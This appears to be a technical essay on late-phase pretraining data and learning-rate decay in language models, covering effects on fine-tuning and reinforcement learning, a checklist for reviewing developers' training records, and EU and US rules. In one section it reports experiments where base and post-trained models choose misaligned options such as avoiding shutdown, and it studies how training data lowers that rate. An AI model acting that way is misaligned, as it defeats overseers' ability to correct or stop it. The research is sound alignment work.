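Fine-tuning on a narrow task usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A late phase could reduce this damage by bringing the model closer to the task in advance. Let $J_P$ be the loss on the original pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data, and suppose fine-tuning takes $K$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. If $L_P$ limits how sharply $J_P$ can curve, one step changes $J_P$ by at most

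$$\tfrac12 L_P\,\eta^2\,\lVert\nabla J_T\rVert^2-\eta\,\nabla J_P\cdot\nabla J_T.$$

For a small enough $\eta$, each step also lowers $J_T$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla J_T\rVert^2$. The squared gradients over the whole of fine-tuning therefore can't add up to more than $2/\eta$ times the total fall in $J_T$. Summing over all steps gives

$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\le L_P\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{\star}\bigr)-\eta\,C,\qquad C=\sum_{k<K}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k),$$

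where $J_T^{\star}$ is the lowest possible loss on the task. The sum $C$ is negative, and so raises the limit, when the two kinds of text pull the parameters in opposite directions. The other term is proportional to what the model still has to learn, and a well-matched late phase shrinks it. This is only an upper limit, so a smaller value doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

In most of the measurements, models had a lower loss on web text after fine-tuning if their late mix had included specialised data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.018 on C4 if its late mix contained mathematics and 3.134 if it didn't. For code, the difference was tiny at that size (3.070 vs. 3.075) but large in a 410-million-parameter model (4.608 vs. 5.032). The models that improved most on the fine-tuning task also tended to keep more of their ability on web text, with a correlation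 of 0.64.

### Starting early against mixing more

Liu and colleagues trained their two smallest models on the code mix, varying when code was introduced, from 12 to 105 billion tokens, and its share of the data, from 10% to 80%. When code entered early, the 80% mix gave the lowest loss on Python after fine-tuning. When it entered at 105 billion tokens, the 80% mix did substantially worse than the 10% mix. Raising the share didn't make up for a late start. A 30% share starting at 84 billion tokens gave worse results than a 10% share starting at 42 billion, even though the model with the 30% share saw more code in total.

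They suggest that a model gradually loses its plasticity, or capacity to adapt to new data. But their learning rate decayed along a cosine almost to zero, so every later start also meant smaller updates. By our calculation, the code in the 30% run had half the summed learning rate of the code in the 10% run, which could explain much of that difference. The learning rate doesn't explain why the 80% run did worse than the 10% run with the same late start, since both had the same learning rate and the 80% run had eight times as much code. Changing the data abruptly at a low learning rate may itself do some harm, as Bilibili's researchers also suspected.

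The same problem affects another of their results, that mixing code or mathematics with web text works better than switching to it entirely. The mixed runs did better at both model sizes, on the target task and on C4. In the 160-million-parameter model, the Python loss was 2.134 with the mix and 2.219 after a complete switch. But the complete switch to code came at 83 billion tokens, when the learning rate was down to about a third of its peak. That run trained on twice as many code tokens as the mixed run, with half the summed learning rate. The FineMath experiments, which varied the learning rate separately, showed that a pure final phase can give the lower loss on the new material if the decay starts late enough, although those models weren't fine-tuned afterwards.

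None of these runs has a separate annealing phase. The code "mid-training" takes up 90% of pretraining, and the decay spans nearly the whole run. The outcomes are also measured as losses, so we don't know how many more problems the models would have solved.

### What reinforcement learning can build on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so its earlier training should matter a great deal. *OctoThinker* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that mid-training prepares models for reinforcement learning. It focused on mathematics and found that a little general instruction data keeps the later training stable.

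In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) extended the question to code and science. They trained seven finished base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion more tokens each. The mix combined web pages and chats with worked solutions, many of them long reasoning traces. They then applied reinforcement learning to most of these models. The table gives an average over mathematics, code and science for three of them, using the best reinforcement-learning mix for each.

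| | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 3.3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After mid-training | 21.1 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| After mid-training and reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 41.8 | 35.1 |

Reinforcement learning worked much less well on base models without mid-training. Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science than it did with mid-training. Granite, Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Nemotron-H, whose pretraining may have included more mathematics, improved moderately.

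This comparison probably exaggerates how much the base models needed mid-training. Runwal and colleagues chose the mathematics problems by running the mid-trained Granite model 16 times on each one and keeping those it solved exactly once. A base model would almost never solve such problems, so it would get very little reward to learn from. Starting with easier problems might have helped. The scores after reinforcement learning also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are partly selected by benchmark performance.

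The comparison between mid-training mixes is cleaner because all the mixes start from the same base model and use the same number of tokens. The next table shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for mixes with and without science problems. In every case the reinforcement learning used only mathematics and code.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 3.3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
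| No science in mid-training, before reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Science in mid-training, before reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| No science in mid-training, after reinforcement learning | 23.1 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| Science in mid-training, after reinforcement learning | 34.0 | 52.9 | 40.9 |

Adding science data to Llama's mid-training made a difference of 1.5 points before reinforcement learning and 11 points after it, so testing only the mid-trained model would have missed most of the effect. Adding science data to the reinforcement learning usually changed the overall average by less than 2 points.

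One reason the late data's effect lasts is that later training can leave most of the mid-trained model intact. In Granite, mid-training changed the weights by 17.5% of their overall size (measured as a vector length), and reinforcement learning then changed them by 0.03%. That small change still added 12 points to Granite's average score, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

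These base models had already finished their own pretraining, so the experiments show what an additional phase can do but not what the models' original annealing contributed.

### What the extra phase cost

Runwal and colleagues say general performance was preserved, and the averages partly support this. The average over six tests fell in five of the seven models, with changes ranging from a gain of 2.5 points for Llama to a loss of 5.5 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. But one of the six tests is GSM8K, which the mathematics data was bound to improve. Granite's six-test average rose by 0.3 points only because its GSM8K score rose by 18. Its average on the other five tests fell by 3.2 points, with drops of more than 5 on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande.

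The damage to the model's handling of long texts was worse. The mid-training sequences had at most 8,000 tokens, and afterwards Granite's score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5. A thousand steps of training on long texts raised it to 38.4. Averaging the weights before those steps (15% base model, 85% mid-trained model) raised the recovered score to 42.2. A late phase can therefore severely damage an ability that its target benchmarks don't test.

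### Late data during reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep training on late data after post-training begins. In October 2026, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, proposed treating every stage as next-token training on a changing mix. The difficulty is reinforcement learning, which normally maximises a reward. They use a version whose gradient also has the form of ordinary text training. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's chance of solving problem $x$, then

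$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{+}(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_\theta^{+}$ is the model's distribution over its correct answers. The model is simply training on its own successes. In practice, each correct answer gets a weight of one over the share of attempts that succeeded, so a rare success counts for more. Post-training then becomes another part of the composite objective, with data that the model writes itself.

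Song and colleagues first tested this with logic puzzles and a model of 124 million parameters. The staged runs used pretraining text, then worked puzzle solutions, then reinforcement learning. The unified runs mixed the solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in varying amounts, into reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the staged reference model solved more of the standard puzzles than any unified model, but the best unified models finished ahead of all the staged ones. The best unified models also did better on larger puzzles than any in training. The unified mixes kept the loss on ordinary text close to that of a model trained without puzzle data, while staged training clearly raised it. Song and colleagues averaged results over only two seeds and compared the best unified runs with six staged configurations. They appear to have tried more unified configurations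 than that, which would give unified training more chances of a lucky result.

The benefits were more mixed in a 0.76-billion-parameter model with ordinary mid-training data. Mixing in this data at up to 5% of the tokens during mathematical reinforcement learning left mathematics accuracy about the same and lowered the loss on held-out mid-training text, whereas staged training raised it. But coding accuracy fell as the share of mid-training data grew. Removing the mid-training data halfway through gave better coding accuracy but less retention than using it throughout.

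Song and colleagues then trained the resulting models to write code, using reinforcement learning without any mid-training data. The models from mixed training started with lower coding accuracy but overtook the staged model on both tests, and the one that had used 5% did best. What a model retains from its late data may therefore matter most in further training.

### Does a deep decay make fine-tuning harder?

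The learning-rate decay could affect fine-tuning even if the data stays the same. Marin's developers found that their model fine-tuned poorly after a first cooldown that ended at $1.7\times10^{-4}$, a tenth of the peak. Fine-tuning improved after they lowered the rate by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens. Their experience runs against the idea that a model becomes harder to adapt once its learning rate has fallen to nearly zero.

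The deeper decay also caused training loss to rise slowly, which the developers traced to growing weights in the layer that produces the token probabilities. A small penalty on that layer's outputs fixed it. The retrospective gives no fine-tuning scores for the two versions, and the better one also had the extra 100 billion tokens of training, so the decay may not explain all of the difference between them.

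A newer and more systematic test suggests the opposite. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares schedules without decay to schedules with it, including decay to zero and to a tenth of the peak, in models of several sizes. After fine-tuning on the same instructions, a model trained without decay could have the highest score even if it had performed worse at the end of pretraining. This score is an average over TruthfulQA, MMLU and AlpacaEval, which judges answers to instructions.

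One possible explanation is that fine-tuning usually has its own falling learning rate, which can remove the noise left by skipping the earlier decay. The model without decay would also have made more progress along the flat directions of the loss. This doesn't explain Marin's trouble, which may have had other causes. The new test is better evidence about the schedule itself, but neither result supports a general rule for larger models or for reinforcement learning. As in the puzzle experiments, a model's score before post-training can be a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

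### From skills to conduct

The evidence so far concerns skills such as solving problems, writing code and following instructions. It doesn't cover dispositions, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request or deceives someone when that would serve its goal. A developer could add text about such behaviour to a late mix as easily as mathematics. But we can't infer from the mathematics results whether that text would have a lasting effect, because safety training during post-training targets some of the same behaviour directly.

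Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about AI systems change how a model behaves when it takes the role of one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of which was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help an AI system pursue its own goals.

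Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on scenarios related to the synthetic documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. On scenarios from textbooks, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. All models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time.

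To study timing, Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout training, only during mid-training, or only in an extra 1 billion tokens afterwards, half of which were repeated mid-training data. In base models, adding them later had a larger effect in both directions. After post-training, the order was less clear. The model trained on good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, while the one trained on them only in the final 1 billion tokens did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

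The effect of bad examples also depended on when the model saw them. The model that saw them throughout training had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the ordinary model. Some of the models that saw them only late in training still had a raised rate. A safety evaluation of the base model alone could miss that difference.

These experiments have one training run per condition, and the early and late versions differ in the amount of data as well as its position in training. Mid-training also raised the learning rate again and lengthened the context. The results therefore show that the effect of a short late intervention can survive this kind of post-training, but they don't show how much the learning-rate decay or the final position contributed. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting over many steps with tools, and the post-training had no reinforcement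 learning. The good examples lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied refusals instead. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. This data included harmful web pages rewritten with an explanation of the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Until then, the models trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. They tested the models after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and again after harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K, which can weaken a model's refusals.

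With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest instruction-tuned models. The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, where starting at about 20% did best. But the researchers also tested a search that discards continuations the model itself predicts will be harmful. This search relies on warning tags in the training text, and it worked best when the tags were present from the beginning.

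Earlier starts also meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't simply rise with the amount of data, so timing probably had some effect. But even their latest start leaves 40% of pretraining for the safety data, far more than a typical annealing phase. Neither study takes one pre-decay checkpoint, adds the same behavioural text at different points of the decay, and compares the models after post-training, so neither measures the specific effect of the annealing phase on behaviour.

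## What should a reviewer demand to know about these phases?

Researchers who train their own models can change the late data and measure the effect, but anyone reviewing another developer's model depends on what that developer provides. The reviewer may be an outside auditor, a regulator, a customer choosing between models, or a validator inside the company. Each must judge whether the developer's account of training supports its claims about the model.

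A reviewer can check a claim that a model scores 75 on GSM8K by running the test. Checking whether it reasons better than its predecessor, or whether it never trained on the test questions, also requires knowing where the score came from, which often depends on what happened in the last few percent of pretraining. Eight kinds of evidence would let a reviewer check such claims, and most are records that a careful developer already keeps.

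### A ledger of phases

The ledger has one row for each phase, listing its token count, optimizer steps, batch size, weight decay, context length and full learning rate schedule. It also has rows for runs that the developer later averaged or threw away. A reviewer can use these numbers to put an upper bound on how far a phase could have moved the model.

Listing steps as well as tokens helps catch mistakes. A column for steps in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* would have shown whether the annealing phase had 40 million or 40 billion tokens.

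Meta's recipe also omits the weight decay of the 405-billion-parameter model. The small models in its scaling-law experiments used a weight decay of 0.1 times the learning rate at each step. The large model may have used the same setting, but a reviewer can't tell from the recipe.

Token totals need care even in a well-documented project, and a ledger should give them both for the late phase as a whole and for a single run. Walsh and colleagues put mid-training at 5–10% of OLMo 2's training compute. Their own token counts for the 7-billion-parameter model give 3.7% for all three late runs together, which reflects the compute the phase used, and 1.3% for any one run, which reflects how much late text went into a single set of parameters.

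A reviewer can also use the ledger to add up the learning rates over a phase's steps. This sum is a better guide than the token count to how far the parameters could move. Each late run of the 7-billion-parameter model had about 12,000 steps and, by our calculation, 0.2% of the whole run's summed learning rate. The model's GSM8K score still nearly tripled, so reviewers should ask about a phase's data even when its share of the summed learning rate is small.

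### The mix the model trained on

Developers often publish a list of datasets with their sizes, but the proportions in that list can differ greatly from those in the data mix. The table compares the pool of late data that Walsh and colleagues assembled for OLMo 2 with the 50-billion-token mix they drew from it.

| Source | Size of source | Share of the pool | Share of the 50B mix | Part of the source used |
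|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 752B | 89% | 47.2% | 3% |
| Academic papers | 58.6B | 7% | 5.9% | 5% |
| FLAN instruction data | 17.0B | 2% | 16.6% | 49% |
| Mathematics | 10.7B | 1.3% | 20.8% | nearly all |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7B | 0.4% | 7.1% | nearly all |
| Stack Exchange | 1.26B | 0.1% | 2.5% | nearly all |

Mathematics and instructions made up more than a third of this late phase, though the sizes of the sources alone would suggest that it was nine tenths web pages with a trace of mathematics. The reviewer should therefore ask what share of the training tokens came from each source, before and after the change, and how many times the model saw each source in each phase.

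Broad categories can leave out as much as dataset sizes do. The prose version of TinyGSM, which contains GSM8K-style problems, made up about 60% of the mathematics collection and so about an eighth of the 50-billion-token mix. The meaning of "web pages" also changed between the phases. For the late mix, the team kept only pages that ranked in the top 7% by one quality classifier and scored at least 2 on another. A reviewer needs to know the filter and threshold used for each filtered source, and which model wrote any synthetic data and from what material.

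### How the developer chose the mix

A log of candidate mixes should include the ones the team abandoned, with the size of each trial model, the number of runs and every benchmark the team looked at. Without the number of candidates, the reviewer can't estimate how much luck inflated the winning mix's score.

Meta used this kind of selection for the main mix as well as the late data. The Llama 3 team trained several small models on a candidate mix, used them to predict how a large model would perform on it, and repeated this for other mixes. It then trained a larger model on the chosen candidate and tested it on "several key benchmarks". To forecast performance, the team fitted how the probability of a benchmark's correct answers depends on training compute, then how accuracy depends on that probability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* demonstrates this method on ARC Challenge and mentions a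 similar one for choosing the pretraining mix.

Meta doesn't list the candidate mixes or name all the benchmarks used to choose between them, so a reviewer can't tell which of the tests in its results helped choose the data. With a full log, the reviewer could set those tests aside and give more weight to the others, or choose new ones.

### Test questions in each phase

A contamination check for pretraining as a whole can make a leak in the late data look negligible. The dataset that brought GPQA questions into Soofi S was 0.05% of the annealing pool and about 0.01% of all the tokens the model trained on. A reviewer should ask, separately for each phase, how the developer searched for matches, how many it found for each benchmark, what it removed, and how scores changed when it left the matches out.

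A search for test questions in the late data can miss paraphrased ones, so the reviewer should also ask where every benchmark-derived dataset came from. One way to test the search is to plant a few hundred paraphrased test questions in a copy of the data and count how many it finds. If it finds few, a clean result is weak evidence that the original data contains no test questions.

### A control run from the pre-decay checkpoint

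A developer who shares the pre-decay checkpoint should include the optimizer's state, because Adam's running averages affect the first steps of the new phase. The control run starts from that checkpoint and repeats the late phase with the same number of tokens, batch size, learning rates and context length, but keeps the old data mix. If the developer averaged several checkpoints or runs, the control needs the same averaging.

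The difference between the two models estimates how much the change of data added during this decay, which is what matters most for the developer's claims. For OLMo 2, this comparison showed that the new data mattered far more on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tests, which a reader could not have inferred from the recipe. To learn whether the decay made the new data more effective, a reviewer also needs the rest of the two-by-two design, with runs at a constant learning rate.

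"The old mix" needs a definition if the mix changed throughout the run, as it did for Llama 3. The best choice is the mix in use just before the late phase, since an average over the whole run would bring back sources the developer had already cut. The control should also use documents the model hasn't seen, if enough remain. Otherwise the experiment would compare new curated text with repeated ordinary text.

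If a released model was made by averaging checkpoints, the reviewer needs to know which checkpoints were averaged, how each was weighted, and how each scored alone. The averaged model may not match any point on a training curve, so a loss or benchmark score logged during training doesn't describe it exactly. The reviewer needs the same details for post-training. Meta averaged Llama 3 models from experiments with different data or settings at each post-training stage, so the finished assistant went through several rounds of averaging.

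### Tests before and after, on more than one run

The reviewer should compare the model's conduct as well as its ability before the late phase, after it, and after post-training. Tests of conduct could measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests or chooses an action that would help it avoid shutdown. Testing only the base model could mislead, since only some of the effects that Tice and colleagues measured lasted through post-training.

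Two training runs can differ by chance even when their recipes are the same. Suppose scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and the developer does $n$ independent runs on each of two mixes. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If $s$ is 1 point, one run on each mix gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be luck. With three runs on each mix the standard error is 0.8, and with eight it is 0.5. Adding more test questions makes each model's score more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

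Some developers already have several runs. The separate scores of OLMo 2's late runs, for example, would give a rough idea of the variation. They wouldn't show how much the result would change with a different pretraining run, which would take far more compute to measure.

### Unplanned changes

Finally, a reviewer should ask for a dated list of what went wrong or changed during training, with the reason for each decision. The Soofi S and Marin 8B teams both changed their schedules partway through, based on how the model was doing at the time. A description of the final recipe alone would leave those changes out.

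Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives an unusually detailed count of interruptions during pretraining of the 405-billion-parameter model. It records 466 over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Most of this matters little to a reviewer, because automatic restarts should leave the model much as it would have been without the interruptions.

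Six of Meta's training interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. The planned interruptions included changes to the settings and updates to the dataset, which could have altered what the model learned. Meta reports few loss spikes and no need to intervene to stop training from diverging, but it doesn't say when it changed the data. When a late phase lasts a day or two, the reviewer should ask which of these events happened during it and what the team did next.

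### If only three are available

A reviewer who can get only three of these items should ask for the pre-decay checkpoint with a control run, then the data mix broken down by source, then the contamination checks for each phase.

The control run comes first because it lets the reviewer measure causes instead of arguing about them. Setting it up requires the late phase's length, batch size and learning rates, so the reviewer also gets the most important row of the ledger. The checkpoint makes any before-and-after test possible, including tests the developer never considered.

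The mix comes second because the control shows how much the new data changed the model but not what that data was. A 20-point gain from general mathematics supports a different claim than the same gain from imitations of the test. Contamination checks come third because leaked questions can go unnoticed even in a detailed table of sources, as the tiny share in Soofi S shows. A reviewer who has all three can partly make up for the missing selection log by testing the model on new questions.

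A reviewer's priorities should depend on what the developer claims. If the developer makes no claims about benchmarks but says the model will refuse dangerous requests after a customer fine-tunes it, repeated tests of the model's behavior matter much more than checks for contamination. A customer who can only use the model through an online service can't inspect a checkpoint, and should ask the developer for the results of a control run instead.

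### Llama 3 and OLMo 2 against the list

Applying the list to two well-known models shows how far apart their public records are.

| Evidence | Llama 3 405B | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of phases | Partly answered: no weight decay or starting rate for annealing, and a doubtful token count | Answered |
| Mix before and after | Partly answered: one overall summary, no shares for the late sources | Answered: full data released |
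| Log of candidate mixes | Partly answered: the method, but not the mixes or all the benchmarks | Answered for the trials in the paper |
| Contamination checks by phase | Partly answered: no training sets of common benchmarks in the annealing data | Partly answered: filtered instruction data that still contained many DROP training examples |
| Pre-decay checkpoint and control run | Unanswered | Answered for the 7B model; outsiders can run the control for the others |
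| Checkpoints averaged | Partly answered: from the annealing phase, number not given | Answered |
| Tests before and after | Partly answered: a separate experiment on two mathematics benchmarks | Partly answered: ten benchmarks of ability |
| Unplanned changes | Partly answered: interruptions over 54 days, but no dates for changes to the mix | Largely answered: training logs released |

Meta could fill most of the gaps in its column by publishing a page of numbers. The exception is the control run, which would need the old checkpoint and new computation. Nobody outside Meta can do that run, because every base model that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists as released is a finished one.

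OLMo 2's remaining gaps differ because a reviewer with enough computing power can investigate them directly. Walsh and colleagues released the training data, the code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so the reviewer can search the data again or test how the models behave before and after mid-training. If an answer is incomplete, the reviewer can still check it by spending time and money.

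For a closed model, a reviewer can start with the system card, the public document in which the developer describes the model's abilities and risks, and check it against the same eight rows. If a row is empty, any claim that depends on the missing information remains unsupported, though the gap isn't evidence that the developer did anything wrong.

### What existing rules require

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, in the 2024 text on Better Regulation, already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation of a model, "including its training and testing process", and the results of its evaluation. On request, they must give this to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, and to national authorities. Annex XI sets the minimum content.

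The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists details of the development process among the required documentation and gives 2 August 2025 as the date the obligations begin to apply. Neither this description nor Article 53 distinguishes between phases of pretraining. The documentation could easily include a record of each phase, but a provider could also describe training in more general terms.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models commits its signatories to transparency and includes a documentation form. The privacy-software company Dastra has a checklist that appears to follow this form, with a field for a general description of the "main steps or stages" of training. This field is the closest any of these rules comes to covering individual phases, but a developer could fill it in by naming an annealing phase without giving its learning rate or the share of data from each source.

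The recommended answers are also short. IBF Solutions' copy of the *Model Documentation Form* suggests 20 words for the model's architecture. Its entry for design specifications covers the developer's reasons and assumptions. A short answer there could explain why the developer chose a late phase, but would have no room for a log of the mixes the developer had tried.

The rules also divide the documentation when one company continues training another's model. According to a recital in the Code's transparency chapter, as published by the European Commission (2025), a company that becomes the provider of a modified model has commitments only for its modification. If it adds a mid-training phase to someone else's base model, its documents need not cover the original annealing. A reviewer would need both companies' documents to reconstruct the composite objective. The form has a field for the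 name and version of the original model, so the reviewer can at least find out whose documents are missing.

The AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template covers content types, data sources and collection methods, and applies to open-source models too. It is central to enforcing transparency, particularly over copyright, and that purpose depends little on when a model saw a text. Such a summary can show that a developer used a mathematics dataset, but not whether the dataset made up 1% of the late phase or 20%.

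In the United States, the closest comparison is bank supervisors' guidance on models used for tasks such as measuring financial risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 version, known as SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Validators who follow the new guidance assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning how well it was designed and built and how good the evidence from its development is. They review the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests run during development. For a language model, this would naturally include the choice of a late-stage data mix, the trial runs behind it and the decision to average several models. The supervisors also want banks to understand the design and development data of models they buy, but accept that a vendor may not share its code, data or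 methods.

But the guidance doesn't cover language models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must rely on their own risk management for these systems. The guidance also isn't enforceable, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and doesn't mention separate phases of training. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the three regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

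On 4 November 2026, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) filled part of this gap with a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including data governance, vendor risk, testing and documentation, but none is specifically about how a developer trained a model. Examiners are to judge a system's risk by what could go wrong, how much it can do without people, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication.

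The OCC framework creates no new requirements, but it raises the problem that validating a model once may not be enough if a vendor later changes it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). For example, a vendor could go back to an old pre-decay checkpoint, anneal it on a new mix and offer the result under the same name. The National Law Review article *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks consider contract terms on audit rights and material changes to a vendor's AI. A new late phase should count as a material change, even if it used only 1% as many tokens as the original training.

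### Cost, secrecy and doubtful value

Most of this list takes developers little extra work. The ledger, the mix, the list of averaged checkpoints and the record of changes should already exist inside the company and mainly need to be put in order. Control runs need computing power, but late phases are usually short. One control for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model takes 50 billion tokens, or 1.3% of what its main phase used.

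For Llama 3 405B, a control run of 40 billion tokens would use about 0.26% of the compute that trained the model. It would take roughly four hours at the speed Meta reports for 16,384 processors with texts of ordinary length, and longer at the full context length. But the same run would need more than half the compute that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Few outside reviewers could afford it, so the developer will usually have to run it while the reviewer sets the conditions and checks the logs.

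The objection is stronger for long late phases. A full control for Soofi S would repeat 6.58 trillion tokens, a quarter of its training. Two shorter runs would take less compute. Both would start from the checkpoint at 20 trillion tokens and decay the learning rate over 100 billion tokens, one on each mix. Together they would use about 0.75% of the model's training tokens. When reporting the result, the reviewer should say that these runs measure the effect of a much shorter phase.

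A control on a smaller model takes even less compute. Meta's 40-billion-token trials on its 8-billion-parameter model each took about 0.005% of the compute used to train its 405-billion-parameter model. Such runs are good for catching a useless or harmful data source, but they are a poor substitute for testing the large model, which may respond differently to the same data.

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. A late mix may take months of experiments to find, and a competitor could copy it with little effort. Article 53 already partly accounts for this. Authorities can request the full technical documentation, while trade secrets are protected in the documents for companies that build on a model.

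A reviewer can also inspect the data and logs confidentially, on the developer's own computers, and publish only the findings. Bank supervision may be a precedent. In July 2026, the three US bank regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (OCC, 2026). It doesn't cover AI developers, but it deals with the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

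Some checks reveal very little about the developer's data. A reviewer could give the developer a program that searches the late-phase data for test questions and returns only the number of matches. The developer could publish the scores of a control run without publishing either mix. Customers could learn something useful from broad shares, such as 20% mathematics and 15% instructions, while competitors would learn little that they couldn't guess.

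But when review is confidential, everyone else has to trust the reviewer, and fewer people look for mistakes. Outsiders couldn't have found the leak in Soofi S under those conditions. The Federal Reserve guidance has a useful standard for confidential reviewers, called effective challenge. They need the expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. An auditor who sees everything but can't publish an unfavourable finding would fail that standard.

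A customer who plans to train a model further has a reason to ask about its late-phase data even if the model passes every test today, because those tests can't cover every later use. In the PRISM experiments, most of the benefit of Llama's late science data appeared only after reinforcement learning. Late phases may deserve less attention from a customer who only wants a model to sort insurance claims. That customer can test the model on insurance claims, and its training history will rarely change the decision.

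Reviewers can match their demands to what is at stake. For a low-risk use, the ledger and the mix may be enough. If a developer relies on the model's training as evidence that it is safe, or that its abilities are general, a control run to check that claim is a modest request. If the model and its control perform and behave alike after the same post-training, over several runs and on tests the developer didn't choose, the reviewer has good reason to spend the remaining time on post-training instead.
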